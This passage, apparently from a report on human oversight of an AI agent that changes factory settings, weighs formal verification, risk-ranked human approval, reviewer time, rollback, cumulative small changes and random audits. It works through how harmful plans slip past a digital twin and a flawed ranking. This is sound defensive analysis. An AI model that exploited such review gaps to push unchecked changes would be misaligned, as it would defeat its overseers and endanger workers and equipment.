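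Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want plants to prove that an agent can't violate critical rules. Formal verification could do this for rules about a controller's commands, such as the maximum speed it may request. Proving a rule about the physical result, such as "the cover never slips", also requires a model of the gripper, and the proof is then only as reliable as the model's friction coefficient.

### Which changes need a person's approval

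If a plant has tested limits and a working rollback, it could let many small changes proceed without human approval and require it only for changes that could injure someone, damage equipment or be hard to undo. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley also link approvals to how critical a change is for safety.

The main argument for fully checking only the most consequential plans is that approvers have limited time and attention. In the illustration with 1,000 plans, suppose the twin also passes 900 of the 950 harmless ones, so 910 plans reach the approver. At 20 minutes each, full checks would take 303 hours, or about 152 shifts with two hours of review in each. If a ranking selects the 110 most consequential plans, the checks take 37 hours, or about 18 shifts. Skipping the others can do little harm if the plant can undo them quickly. For example, if monitoring detects a poor schedule within an hour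 and restores the old one, the line loses at most an hour's output, about 257 parts.

The ranking can be wrong, and a dangerous plan with a low rank gets no human check. Suppose seven of the 10 harmful plans are among the 110 ranked highest and three are among the other 800. An approver with enough time catches 80 percent of the seven, so on average 1.4 of them reach the line along with the three unchecked plans, making 4.4. If the approver rushes through all 910 and catches 30 percent of the harmful plans, seven reach the line. Ranking is better in this case, but if only three of the 10 were in the top group, 7.6 would reach the line and the rushed review would be slightly better.

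A ranking based on the twin's predictions is especially likely to fail in this way. The twin passed those 10 plans because it predicted no serious harm, so a ranking by predicted harm would put them near the bottom. Ranking plans by facts that don't come from the twin is safer. Such facts include whether the line has ever run at the new setting, whether people work nearby and which other programs use the changed value.

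The ranking also has to account for small changes that add up. Ten changes of 0.4 seconds might each look minor, but together they would take station 2 from 14 seconds to 10. A rule could prevent this by requiring every change to be measured from the last setting that a person fully checked.

Random checks of low-ranked plans are another safeguard, but they find rare errors slowly. An approver who checks 40 of the 800 has a 14 percent chance of picking at least one of the three harmful plans. Such checks are more likely to reveal a rule that misjudges a whole category of changes.
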